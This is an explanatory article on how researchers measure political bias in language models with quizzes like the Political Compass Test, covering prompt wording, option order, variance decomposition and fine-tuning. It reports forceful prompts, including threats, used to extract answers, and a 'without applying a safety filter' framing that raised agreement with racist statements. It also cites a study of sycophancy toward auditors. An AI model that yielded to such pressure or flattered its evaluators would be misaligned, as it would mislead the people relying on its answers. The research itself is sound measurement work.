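# Measuring political bias in language models without relying on questionnaires

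## How questionnaires have been used to place language models politically

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about political topics such as taxes, abortion, immigration and elections. Loosely speaking, a model has a political bias when its answers tend to favour one political side. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have mostly looked for such bias by giving models political quizzes written for people and reporting the result as the model's position. The best known is the Political Compass Test (PCT), a public set of 62 statements that produces an economic and a social score. A questionnaire measure is any score based on a model's choices among fixed answers to political statements.

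People outside universities now care about the result. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an autumn 2025 test of seven chatbots, describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of public information and cites research in which conversations with them changed people's opinions. A US executive order restricts federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality", and OpenAI and Anthropic have built evaluations of political bias in their models. Outsiders who want to check a claim of neutrality need a measure, and a free quiz is the cheapest one available.

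### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but is poor at answering questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte explain in *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023) that, for ChatGPT, human trainers wrote examples of good answers and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers also ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used such rankings to build a reward model, a second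 program that scores answers. OpenAI then adjusted the chat model so that its answers earned high scores. A political lean could enter through the web text, the trainers' judgements or the filters that companies add afterwards.

A model's prompt is all the text it receives, including the question and any instructions and context that the user or the company adds. The same prompt can lead to different answers because the program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3, ten fresh runs will produce roughly seven "agree" answers and three "disagree" answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most likely one. This makes a score repeatable, but it also makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split.

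Quiz results can change visibly between runs. When Hartmann and his co-authors gave ChatGPT 38 German political statements a second time, in the same words and order, its agreement with the German Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8%, a difference of two or three statements. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise fairly well. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, varied temperature and two other sampling settings in several small open models and found little systematic effect on PCT scores.

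### From 62 answers to two coordinates

Each item of the Political Compass Test (PCT) is a single sentence, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) count seven items on country and world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

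Questionnaires are given to a model one item at a time. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) built each prompt from a neutral opening, the statement, the allowed answers and a request to choose one. He put every item in a fresh chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Models often reply with a sentence or a paragraph instead of just naming an option, so Rozado used GPT-3.5 to identify which option each reply expressed. Its classifications matched his own 93% of the time on a sample of 119 replies from chat models. If a reply contained no usable choice, he tried again, up to ten times. Unusable replies were common with some models. They made up a third of GPT-4's replies, mostly because the model disclaimed any political preference. Rozado ran each test ten times per model and averaged the scores.

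In 2025, Brookings reused his prompt wording, asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer. When a chatbot refused to choose, Brookings repeated the demand up to five times. Most chatbots chose an answer after one or two repeats, but Gemini kept refusing. A published coordinate therefore depends on several such decisions, and two teams that both "ran the PCT" may have made them differently.

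The quiz website converts the 62 answers into an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian (favouring less control over private life) on the social axis; positive scores mean right and authoritarian. The website does not publish its formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a weighted sum to the resulting scores. On 50 sets held out of the fitting, the reconstruction was off by about 0.003 points, which is close enough for practical purposes.

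Eighteen items count only towards the economic score and 43 only towards the social score. One item, on restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, counts towards neither. Debevc and colleagues tried all four options for it on the website and the result stayed the same. An earlier reconstruction by other researchers found 17 economic and 45 social items, so the exact split is open to dispute, but the overall shape is not. Switching from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for a social item. These figures are consistent, since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20, the full width of an axis.

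The economic score varies more than the social score because it depends on few, heavily weighted items. Based on the variances that Debevc and colleagues report, random answers give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. An economic score of −2 from a single run is therefore well within the range that random answers produce.

A miniature version with invented items and weights shows the arithmetic. Two items feed the economic score and two feed the social score.

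| Invented item | Axis | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state should own the railways | Economic | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Taxes on high incomes are too high | Economic | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Schools should above all teach obedience | Social | −0.25 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Adults may take what drugs they like at home | Social | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

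Suppose a model answers "agree", "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "agree". Its economic score is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 and its social score is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, which puts it slightly left and slightly libertarian. Now suppose that on the tax item the model's probabilities are 0.6 for "strongly disagree" and 0.4 for "disagree". Some runs will give an economic score of −0.8 and others −0.5. A researcher who can read the probabilities can calculate the expected score without sampling. The tax item contributes 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.38, so the expected economic score is −0.3 − 0.38 = −0.68. Debevc and colleagues scored open models in this way. Many commercial chatbots do not expose the probabilities, so researchers have to estimate their scores from repeated runs.

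The same table shows why a score near zero is hard to interpret. A model that strongly agrees with both economic items gets −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 and looks like a centrist, although it has taken an extreme option twice. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scored close to the centre. Half of its most likely answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, exactly what chance would give, so the model was probably not responding to the statements at all. In the largest Gemma model they tested, 71% of the economic answers pointed left and more than a quarter pointed right, a mixture that the single coordinate hides. A score of zero also doesn't represent the average voter anywhere. The items date from 2001, and opinion on many of them has changed since.

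### Other quizzes and opinion surveys

The 8 Values test works much like the PCT but reports results on four axes, each as a pair of percentages: equality against markets, nation against internationalism, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used a 70-item questionnaire of this type. Each item has five options, including a neutral one, scored from −2 to +2.

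The 16-question Political Typology Quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, sorts respondents into groups along one line, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Some questions are about the Democrats and Republicans, whom nearly all the chatbots in the Brookings test rated equally or declined to rate. The Pew quiz and the PCT can place the same model differently. Brookings found that xAI's Grok had moved clearly to the right on the PCT since Rozado's earlier test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

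Researchers can also use opinion surveys to see whose answers a model's answers resemble, rather than placing the model on a quiz author's political map. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that thousands of Americans had answered. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each answer option. They could then compare this distribution with the distribution of answers from any of 60 groups, including Democrats and conservatives.

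They measured how far apart two distributions are with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of places moved. For example, a question might have four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", with 100 party supporters splitting 50, 30, 20 and 0 and a model splitting 20, 30, 30 and 20. Turning the supporters' distribution into the model's means moving 10 answers two places, from the first option to the third, and 20 answers three places, from the first to the fourth. That takes 20 + 60 = 80 steps per 100 answers, so the distance is 0.8.

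Santurkar and colleagues then divided by the largest possible distance, which is 3 for four options, and subtracted the result from 1. In the example, the alignment score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. They averaged this score over all questions, so 1 means identical distributions and 0 means complete opposition. They chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If every supporter answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one place away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three places away and scores 0. A measure that only checked for matching answers would give both models the same score. Refusals have no place in the order, so Santurkar and colleagues compared those separately.

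### The left-libertarian finding

The first results placed ChatGPT on the left. In early 2023 Hartmann and colleagues reported on its answers to the PCT and to two voting advice tools, which are websites that match a voter's opinions with party positions. Their 630 prompts covered 130 different statements, some of them several times. In the German tool, ChatGPT agreed with the Greens on 72.4% of the statements, with the conservatives on 55.3% and with the nationalists on 38.2%. The Dutch tool also ranked a green party first, and the PCT placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the map.

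Santurkar and colleagues found something similar with survey data, though the lean can look small in their figures. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned with human feedback, had an alignment score of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with people who called themselves very conservative. The older base model davinci scored 0.774 and 0.772. The tuned model was therefore further from both groups, especially from people who called themselves very conservative. On religion, however, it gave rather conservative answers.

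Rozado ran a broader study around the turn of 2024, giving 11 tests to 24 chat models. The models' average position on the Political Compass Test was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, and most of the other tests also placed most models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most models as centrists. Five base models did not show this lean, but their answers were so often incoherent that Rozado drew no conclusion from them.

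This early agreement was partly about a single product, GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2024 and found 12 papers that had given the PCT to a language model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five also tested other models.

Later studies still use the quizzes and cover far more models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) adopted the PCT partly because so many others had. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT with people. ChatGPT placed itself on a left–right scale, then answered 16 questions on political economy. Its answers resembled those of European survey respondents who were further left than ChatGPT had placed itself. *MÖVE* (June 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, still described the PCT as a common way to position models. Bućan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 26 models in which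 96.3% of placements were left-libertarian.

Several papers from 2026 now use the quizzes to measure change. Bućan and colleagues measured how far political role descriptions shift the answers of seven leading models. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) did the same with moral values, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compared PCT scores before and after fine-tuning. A before-and-after difference depends less on the map's arbitrary zero point, but it is still affected by anything that makes the answers themselves unstable.

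### Reliability, validity and ecological validity

In survey research, reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. Brookings put each quiz question three times to Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, and Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. Rozado's results typically varied by only about 8% between repeats of a whole test, but a total score can stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions. Changing the wording or the order of the options tests reliability more severely than plain repetition.

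Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to capture. If a quiz score reflects a general political lean, it should help predict the same model's answers to other political questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland. On a Swiss voter questionnaire, models mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. On the referenda, the models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes. That comparison included only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate link. The referendum test also produced odd results, such as Grok voting no on 45 of the 48 proposals, progressive and conservative alike.

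Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions resemble real use. Röttger and colleagues point out that people bring political subjects to chatbots, but seldom as survey questions. Someone may ask for help with an essay on drug laws, or for an explanation of a tax proposal, and read several paragraphs in reply. A forced choice among four labels can't show which arguments come first in those paragraphs, which get more space, or which are missing. The lean found in early studies does seem to persist in open-ended answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined such answers from eight models and again found all of them on the libertarian left. The size of the lean depended on whether the paper counted the arguments a model covered, the ones it put first, or the ones it developed at length. GPT-4o opened on the left-wing side of economic issues in 61.1% of its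 answers, and Grok 4 in 52.3%.

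## Checking how far wording and answer format move a questionnaire score

Anyone who gives a model a political questionnaire has to choose an opening question, an order for the options and a method for extracting an answer. These choices have nothing to do with politics, so they should barely change a reliable score. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on survey research which found that reversing the order of the options has little or no effect on people's answers, although changing the wording affects them somewhat. Models' answers change far more, and researchers who used the Political Compass Test (PCT) were slow to check for this.

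### What the 2024 tests found

Of the 12 PCT papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, ten used a forced-choice prompt, which is an instruction to pick one of the four options. Eight did not report their sampling settings, and only three tested anything beyond repeating the same prompt. In one of those three, Hartmann and colleagues negated the statements, and ChatGPT looked substantially more centrist.

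Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 PCT statements to ten chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, at temperature zero. When they listed the options but did not tell the model to choose, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 never picked an option. The other version of GPT-3.5 picked one once. Two versions of Mistral 7B chose an option most often, for 76% and 71% of the statements. The team read 100 of the unusable replies. The model stressed that it could not hold opinions in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only six. Most of these replies would have informed a user, but the PCT cannot score them.

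The team next tried four increasingly forceful instructions, from "only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the threats appeared, and one Mistral model complied every time. That same winter, Rozado used different wording and got a usable choice in about two thirds of GPT-4's replies. So whether a model gets a PCT score at all can depend on how forcefully the researcher asks for an answer and in what words. A forced answer also shows what the model does when told to drop its default behaviour, rather than what it does by default.

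For the two models that complied most, Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question, using ten versions with the same meaning. These are the widest gaps they describe:

| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on … | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive … | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive … | −1.5 | −1.9 |
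| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on … | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Across ten versions of the prompt, each model's position on the Political Compass Test (PCT) map moved by about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's 2020 chart. The word "perceive" moved Mistral away from the economic centre but left GPT-3.5 close to it, so no fixed correction for that word would work. A team that asked both models how they "perceive" each statement would report a gap of 4.5 economic points between them, while two teams that used "perspective" for Mistral and "state your opinion" for GPT-3.5 would find a gap of 0.4. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Both models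 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout.

The last experiment removed the answer options and had the models write an opinion piece, a blog post or a podcast answer about each statement, still with an instruction to take a clear side. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and it matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when choosing an option but mostly disagreed with them when writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. No statement changed in the other direction. Rewording also affected the written answers, with GPT-3.5 giving contradictory answers on 13 statements and Mistral on ten.

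### Sampling settings matter less than wording

That experiment used models from early 2024 and varied only the text of the prompt. Kamal and colleagues used the same opening questions with newer small models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They crossed ten prompts with two values each of temperature, top-k and the number of beams. Top-k limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Beams are candidate continuations that the program follows in parallel before keeping the most probable one.

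They tested the settings with analysis of variance, which compares how much scores vary between groups (here, prompts or settings) with how much they vary within them. The ratio of between-group to within-group variation is called F, and a value near 1 means the grouping makes no visible difference. Temperature and top-k had no detectable effect on either axis in any of the four models. The number of beams affected both of Falcon's scores and Llama 3's social score.

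Wording had a significant effect on the economic score of all four models, with F ranging from 3.4 for Falcon to 102 for Gemma. On the social axis, it clearly affected only Gemma (F = 818). This difference between the axes may not be general, since a compressed one-billion-parameter Llama model showed the reverse, with a strong effect on the social score and none on the economic one. On the 8 Values test, wording affected 14 of the 16 scores (four scores for each of four models). F indicates how easy an effect is to detect, not how many points it moves a score, so these results show that wording matters but not how much.

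In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, where models answered the PCT while playing invented characters, the larger models were mostly unaffected by the order of the answer options but still sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Reordering the options moved the average position of Llama 3.1 70B by less than 0.1 points, while rephrasing the prompt moved it by about 0.7. Mistral 7B moved by more than a point in both tests.

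### Measuring many versions of the same test

A researcher can sample many prompts instead of choosing one. Debevc and colleagues did this in September 2026 with eight open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, because many users run compressed versions.

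A configuration in their design is one complete way of giving the test. It fixes the language (14 choices), any framing text before the statement (six), the wording of the instruction (five), whether the question or the options come first (two), the labels on the options, such as A–D or 1–4 (four), and the arrangement of the options (four). This gives 13,440 possible configurations. They drew 300 with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws so that every setting appears about as often as intended. Each language appeared about 21 times and each instruction about 60 times. With 62 statements per configuration, every model gave 18,600 answers at each precision level. They scored the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without sampling, and repeated the procedure with the model playing five political roles.

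Language was among the strongest influences, often shifting a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the labels and the order of the options also had visible effects, while numerical precision had the smallest. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the PCT's official language versions and notes that this design measures the effects of language and translation together. A slightly stronger verb in one translation could produce the same shift, so the language effect need not mean that a model's political leanings differ between Slovenian and French.

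### Why the order of the options can look like politics

Models often favour the first option, or a particular label such as "A", regardless of the statement. The four arrangements cancel out both effects. The table shows how two models that ignore the statement would answer.

| Arrangement | Options as shown | Always picks the first | Always picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A strongly disagree … D strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
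| Answers reversed | A strongly agree … D strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | D strongly disagree … A strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D strongly agree … A strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Each habit produces two strong agreements and two strong disagreements, which average to zero. If a researcher uses only the standard arrangement, a model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees with everything. This doesn't shift the economic score, because agreement is the right-wing answer on nine items and the left-wing answer on the other nine. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way on 31 items and the other way on 12, which leaves 19 items after the rest cancel. A strong answer on a social item moves the score about 0.235 points from the middle (half of 0.47), so the total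 shift is roughly 19 × 0.235, or 4.5 points.

Using the exact weights, Debevc and colleagues place strong disagreement with every item at about (0, +4.36) and describe that position as authoritarian. The size fits the arithmetic, but the sign looks like a mistake. Agreement is the authoritarian answer on most of the social items, such as "an eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth", so strong disagreement should land near −4.36, on the libertarian side, and strong agreement near +4.36.

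The correct sign matters for the well-known left-libertarian result. The chat models in Rozado's study averaged −4.19 on the social axis, about the score a model would get by strongly disagreeing with every statement. This does not show that those models did so, because the same answers would have given an economic score of zero, and theirs averaged −3.69. But a habit of disagreeing could distort the social score more than the economic one.

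The same imbalance helps explain the written answers from 2024. Every reversal that Röttger and colleagues found went from agreement to disagreement, and on the social axis most of these changes (85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral) went in the libertarian direction. If a model began to disagree with social items at random, about 72% of the changes would be libertarian, because disagreeing counts as libertarian on 31 of the 43 items. Part of the apparent political shift may be a general readiness to disagree when writing at length.

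A prompt can also push a model towards agreement. One of the framing texts that Debevc and colleagues used told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing, scores were more authoritarian with this text in all 12 versions tested, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The economic score moved by at most 0.8 points, as expected given that the economic items are balanced. On a four-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, average agreement rose by 1.3 steps for a statement about racial superiority and by 1.2 steps for one about astrology. It seems more likely that the text made the models agree with whatever statement followed than that it changed their views on astrology. Reversing the order of the options does not fix this, because a model that always agrees will choose "agree" wherever it appears.

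### Why a score near the origin may be noise

Cancelling these habits means that random answers, a preference for the first option and a preference for "A" all score (0, 0), the same as a true moderate. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual answers. Debevc and colleagues calculated the share of answers that pointed left or libertarian and the share that were "strongly" agree or disagree. Random answering would give 0.50 for both.

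Gemma 3 1B's answers pointed left no more often than chance, but it picked a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic items, which a moderate would be unlikely to do. Gemma 3 27B answered more like a moderate when told to act as a centrist. Its share of strong economic answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Another check is to have the model play a role. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no assigned role, −7.42 when playing a Marxist and +6.94 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire. A model that ignored the statements could not produce that range. The 1B model stayed near the origin in every role, which suggests that the test measured almost nothing about it. Responding to a role rules out a mere preference for one place in the list of answer options, but it doesn't prove that a model understands politics, since the model may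 rely on familiar associations between words.

### Splitting the variation into its parts

A single prompt hides two kinds of uncertainty. The model may be undecided between options under that prompt, and it may answer differently under another one. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard result, the law of total variance:

Var[C] = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

Here C is the score on one axis and s is a configuration. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right is the variance of the score within each configuration, averaged over all configurations. They call it response entropy, although it is a variance and not the entropy of information theory. The second term is the variance of the expected score across configurations, which they call prompt sensitivity.

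Suppose a test has one item, worth −1 for "agree" and +1 for "disagree", and two possible wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "agree" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected score | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Variance within the wording | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Response entropy is the average of 0.64 and 0.96, which is 0.80. The two expected scores have a mean of −0.2 and each is 0.4 away from it, so prompt sensitivity is 0.4² = 0.16. Total uncertainty is 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96, and most of it comes from variation in the model's answers to the same wording rather than from changes in wording.

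Suppose the researcher now sets the temperature to zero (greedy decoding). The model always answers "agree" under wording 1, scoring −1, and always answers "disagree" under wording 2, scoring +1. Response entropy drops to zero, but prompt sensitivity rises to 1.00, so the total is no smaller than before. A team that ran only wording 1, ten times, would get −1 every time and might well call the result reliable.

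Debevc and colleagues saw this trade-off in real models. When they varied the temperature between 0 and 2 in the four largest models, total variation stayed roughly flat, but low temperatures reduced response entropy and raised prompt sensitivity, especially in the Qwen models. Röttger and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature zero, which probably accounts for part of the three-point gaps between their paraphrases. Temperature can also change how far each wording's score departs from the average without changing the average itself, which helps explain why Kamal and colleagues found almost no effect of temperature but a strong effect of wording.

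Prompt sensitivity divides further into a share for each factor and a residual. Suppose the expected economic scores are −3.0 and −2.0 for two wordings in English, and −2.2 and −1.6 for the same wordings in Slovenian. The variance of these four scores is 0.26. The English average is −2.5 and the Slovenian average is −1.9, each 0.3 from the overall mean of −2.2, so language accounts for 0.3² = 0.09. The wording averages are −2.6 and −1.8, each 0.4 from the mean, so wording accounts for 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.01 arises because changing the wording shifts the score by 1.0 in English but only 0.6 in Slovenian. In the full study, the residual includes all such interactions between factors, because 300 configurations are too few to estimate each one separately.

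Running one prompt a hundred times reduces the error from response entropy but not the error from the choice of prompt, which falls only with more prompts.

### Letting the model write before it chooses

All the variations so far keep the bare multiple-choice format, but Debevc and colleagues also ran an English-only version in which the model first wrote a free answer. The program then added a short cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the model's probabilities for the four options. When the free answer took a clear position, the selected option matched it 95% of the time, though only 75% of the time for Gemma 3 1B.

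When the models wrote first, their average score moved left by 0.65 points on the economic axis and toward libertarian by 0.72 on the social axis. These figures are uncertain because only 12 configurations per model matched exactly between the two formats, and the range of plausible values included zero once the analysis allowed for differences between models. The shift was larger and clearer when the Qwen models used their "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering. Relative to direct choice, their scores moved by −1.91 points on the economic axis and −1.54 on the social axis.

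Scores from the thinking mode also varied less from prompt to prompt. On the social axis, their spread was typically 56% of the spread without thinking. On the economic axis, scores with thinking were a third of a point to the left of the same models' scores without it, so the thinking mode was not simply measuring the same position more precisely. The two modes also used different recommended sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

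In the 2024 tests, by contrast, most of the changes in economic score were to the right when models wrote their answers instead of choosing from options. Asking for written answers evidently changes the score, but the direction depends on the models and the procedure, so adding a constant can't convert a multiple-choice coordinate into a written-answer one.

### What survives the averaging

Even so, defenders of the questionnaires can point out that the scores keep falling on the same side. Debevc and colleagues averaged over languages, wordings and arrangements and still found the larger models left of centre and on the libertarian side. The lean also appears in individual items. The table gives the share of most likely answers that pointed left or libertarian when the model had no assigned role.

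| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A share of 0.71 means about 13 of the 18 economic items, compared with nine by chance. A habit of disagreeing can't explain the social column, because the calculation finds the share separately for the group of 31 items and the group of 12, then averages the two. A model that always disagreed would score 1 in one group and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.50. This is probably the best evidence that the lean in these models is related to the content of the statements.

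The rise with size has two possible explanations. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found a stronger left lean in larger models, and suggests that they absorb more of the ideological patterns in their training text. Debevc and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that small models answer partly at random, which pulls their scores towards the origin, while larger models answer more consistently. If so, the larger models need not be more left-wing. The shares in the table fit both explanations, so a more extreme coordinate is weak evidence of a stronger lean when the models differ in size.

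Different tests also tend to give similar results. Rozado's 11 tests mostly did so even though he chose the wording around each item at random from 18 openings and 28 closing instructions. When he repeated the tests with the temperature lowered to 0.1 and no closing instruction, the chat models gave more unusable replies, but their scores hardly changed. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six of its models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the PCT and a Pew typology test. Each model was also closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of a pool of 1,540 Pew survey questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) replaced the questionnaire with role-play over several turns, and seven of its eight models still leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant amount.

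*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that much of this research has poor methods but argues that so many matching results must reflect something real. That argument works only if the studies don't share the same errors. Many of them used the same few models, the same forced choice and quizzes in which agreement more often points one way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) shows that this imbalance can mislead. Across 29 psychological instruments, models' answers looked consistent mainly where few items were reverse-keyed, meaning worded so that agreement counts in the opposite direction. The correlation between the share of such items and the apparent consistency was −0.95. None of the instruments was political, so the figure does not apply directly to political quizzes.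 But agreement between two quizzes is much stronger evidence when both balance their items, as the PCT does on its economic axis but not on its social one.

With that reservation, the direction of the lean seems fairly secure for most of the larger models tested, but a precise coordinate does not. The average over 300 configurations depends on the languages and wordings chosen, and another reasonable choice would give a different average. Changing the language often moves a score by more than half a point, and having the model write or reason before answering can move it by up to two, so a one-point gap between models in different studies means very little. Bućan and colleagues go further and argue that when a model's position changes with the method of measurement, how it changes describes the model better than the position itself.

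Averaging over 300 ways of presenting a questionnaire does not bring the test closer to ordinary use either, because the model is still answering a questionnaire. Even the 2024 essay prompts told the model to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) partly addresses this by combining formats. For each social media post by a politician, the model answers five direct questions about support or agreement and also writes a reply and a comment. Comparing these shows whether a stance appears only in answers to the direct questions.

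A basic check is practical for someone who has to judge a published PCT score. Testing 62 statements in ten wordings, each with four arrangements of the options, takes 2,480 requests per model. If the model's probabilities are not available, running each request five times at the normal temperature raises the total to 12,400. The results should include the average, the spread across wordings, the share of items pointing each way and the share of unusable replies. Debevc and colleagues used about 40 hours of computing on graphics processors for all their direct-choice tests, and about 672 for the versions with written answers.

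## Checking what fine-tuning does to a questionnaire score

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a narrow job, such as summarising scientific papers or solving maths problems. People generally don't expect this training to change the model's politics, so a valid measure of politics should give much the same result before and after. Kamal and colleagues tested this on the PCT in the same paper that compared opening questions and sampling settings.

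### Four models and eight training sets

They used the same four small models as in those comparisons. For each of four tasks, they chose one politically neutral dataset as a control and one full of political text.

| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General chat | US voters discussing politics with language models |
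| Question answering | Maths problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

The team fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights that modify the effect of the originals. They also compressed the models to four bits per weight.

Each model then existed in nine versions, the original and eight fine-tuned ones. Ten opening questions and eight combinations of sampling settings gave 80 PCT runs per version, or 2,880 in all. The team completed 2,693 of these, because it discarded any run in which a fine-tuned model failed to answer a statement. Repeating the experiment with the 8 Values test produced 2,704 results.

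### What the two-way analysis found

Because the opening question also affects the score, Kamal and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance. It estimates the effect of fine-tuning, the effect of the opening question and their interaction, meaning how much one effect depends on the other. Suppose the original model has an economic score of −3 with one opening question and −2 with another. If the fine-tuned version scores −1.5 and −0.5, fine-tuning has added 1.5 points in both cases, so there is no interaction. If it scores −1.5 and −2.5, there is an interaction, because fine-tuning has moved the score right with the first question and left with the second. When the scores violated the method's assumptions, the team ran the analysis on their ranks instead.

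These are the F values for fine-tuning:

| Model | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 | 44.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 19.0 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.3 | 221 |

Seven of the eight effects were statistically significant, meaning that differences this large would rarely appear by chance if fine-tuning did nothing. The exception was Falcon's economic score (p = 0.88). Maths problems moved that score by 1.1 points in one direction and political questions moved it by 0.6 in the other, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the average. Kamal and colleagues also describe the interaction as significant, but in their figures this holds only for Gemma and Mistral. On 8 Values, a simple before-and-after comparison found significant differences in 15 of 16 scores.

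They then counted, for each model, the tasks in which fine-tuning significantly shifted the PCT score:

| Model | Social, neutral text | Social, political text | Economic, neutral text | Economic, political text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
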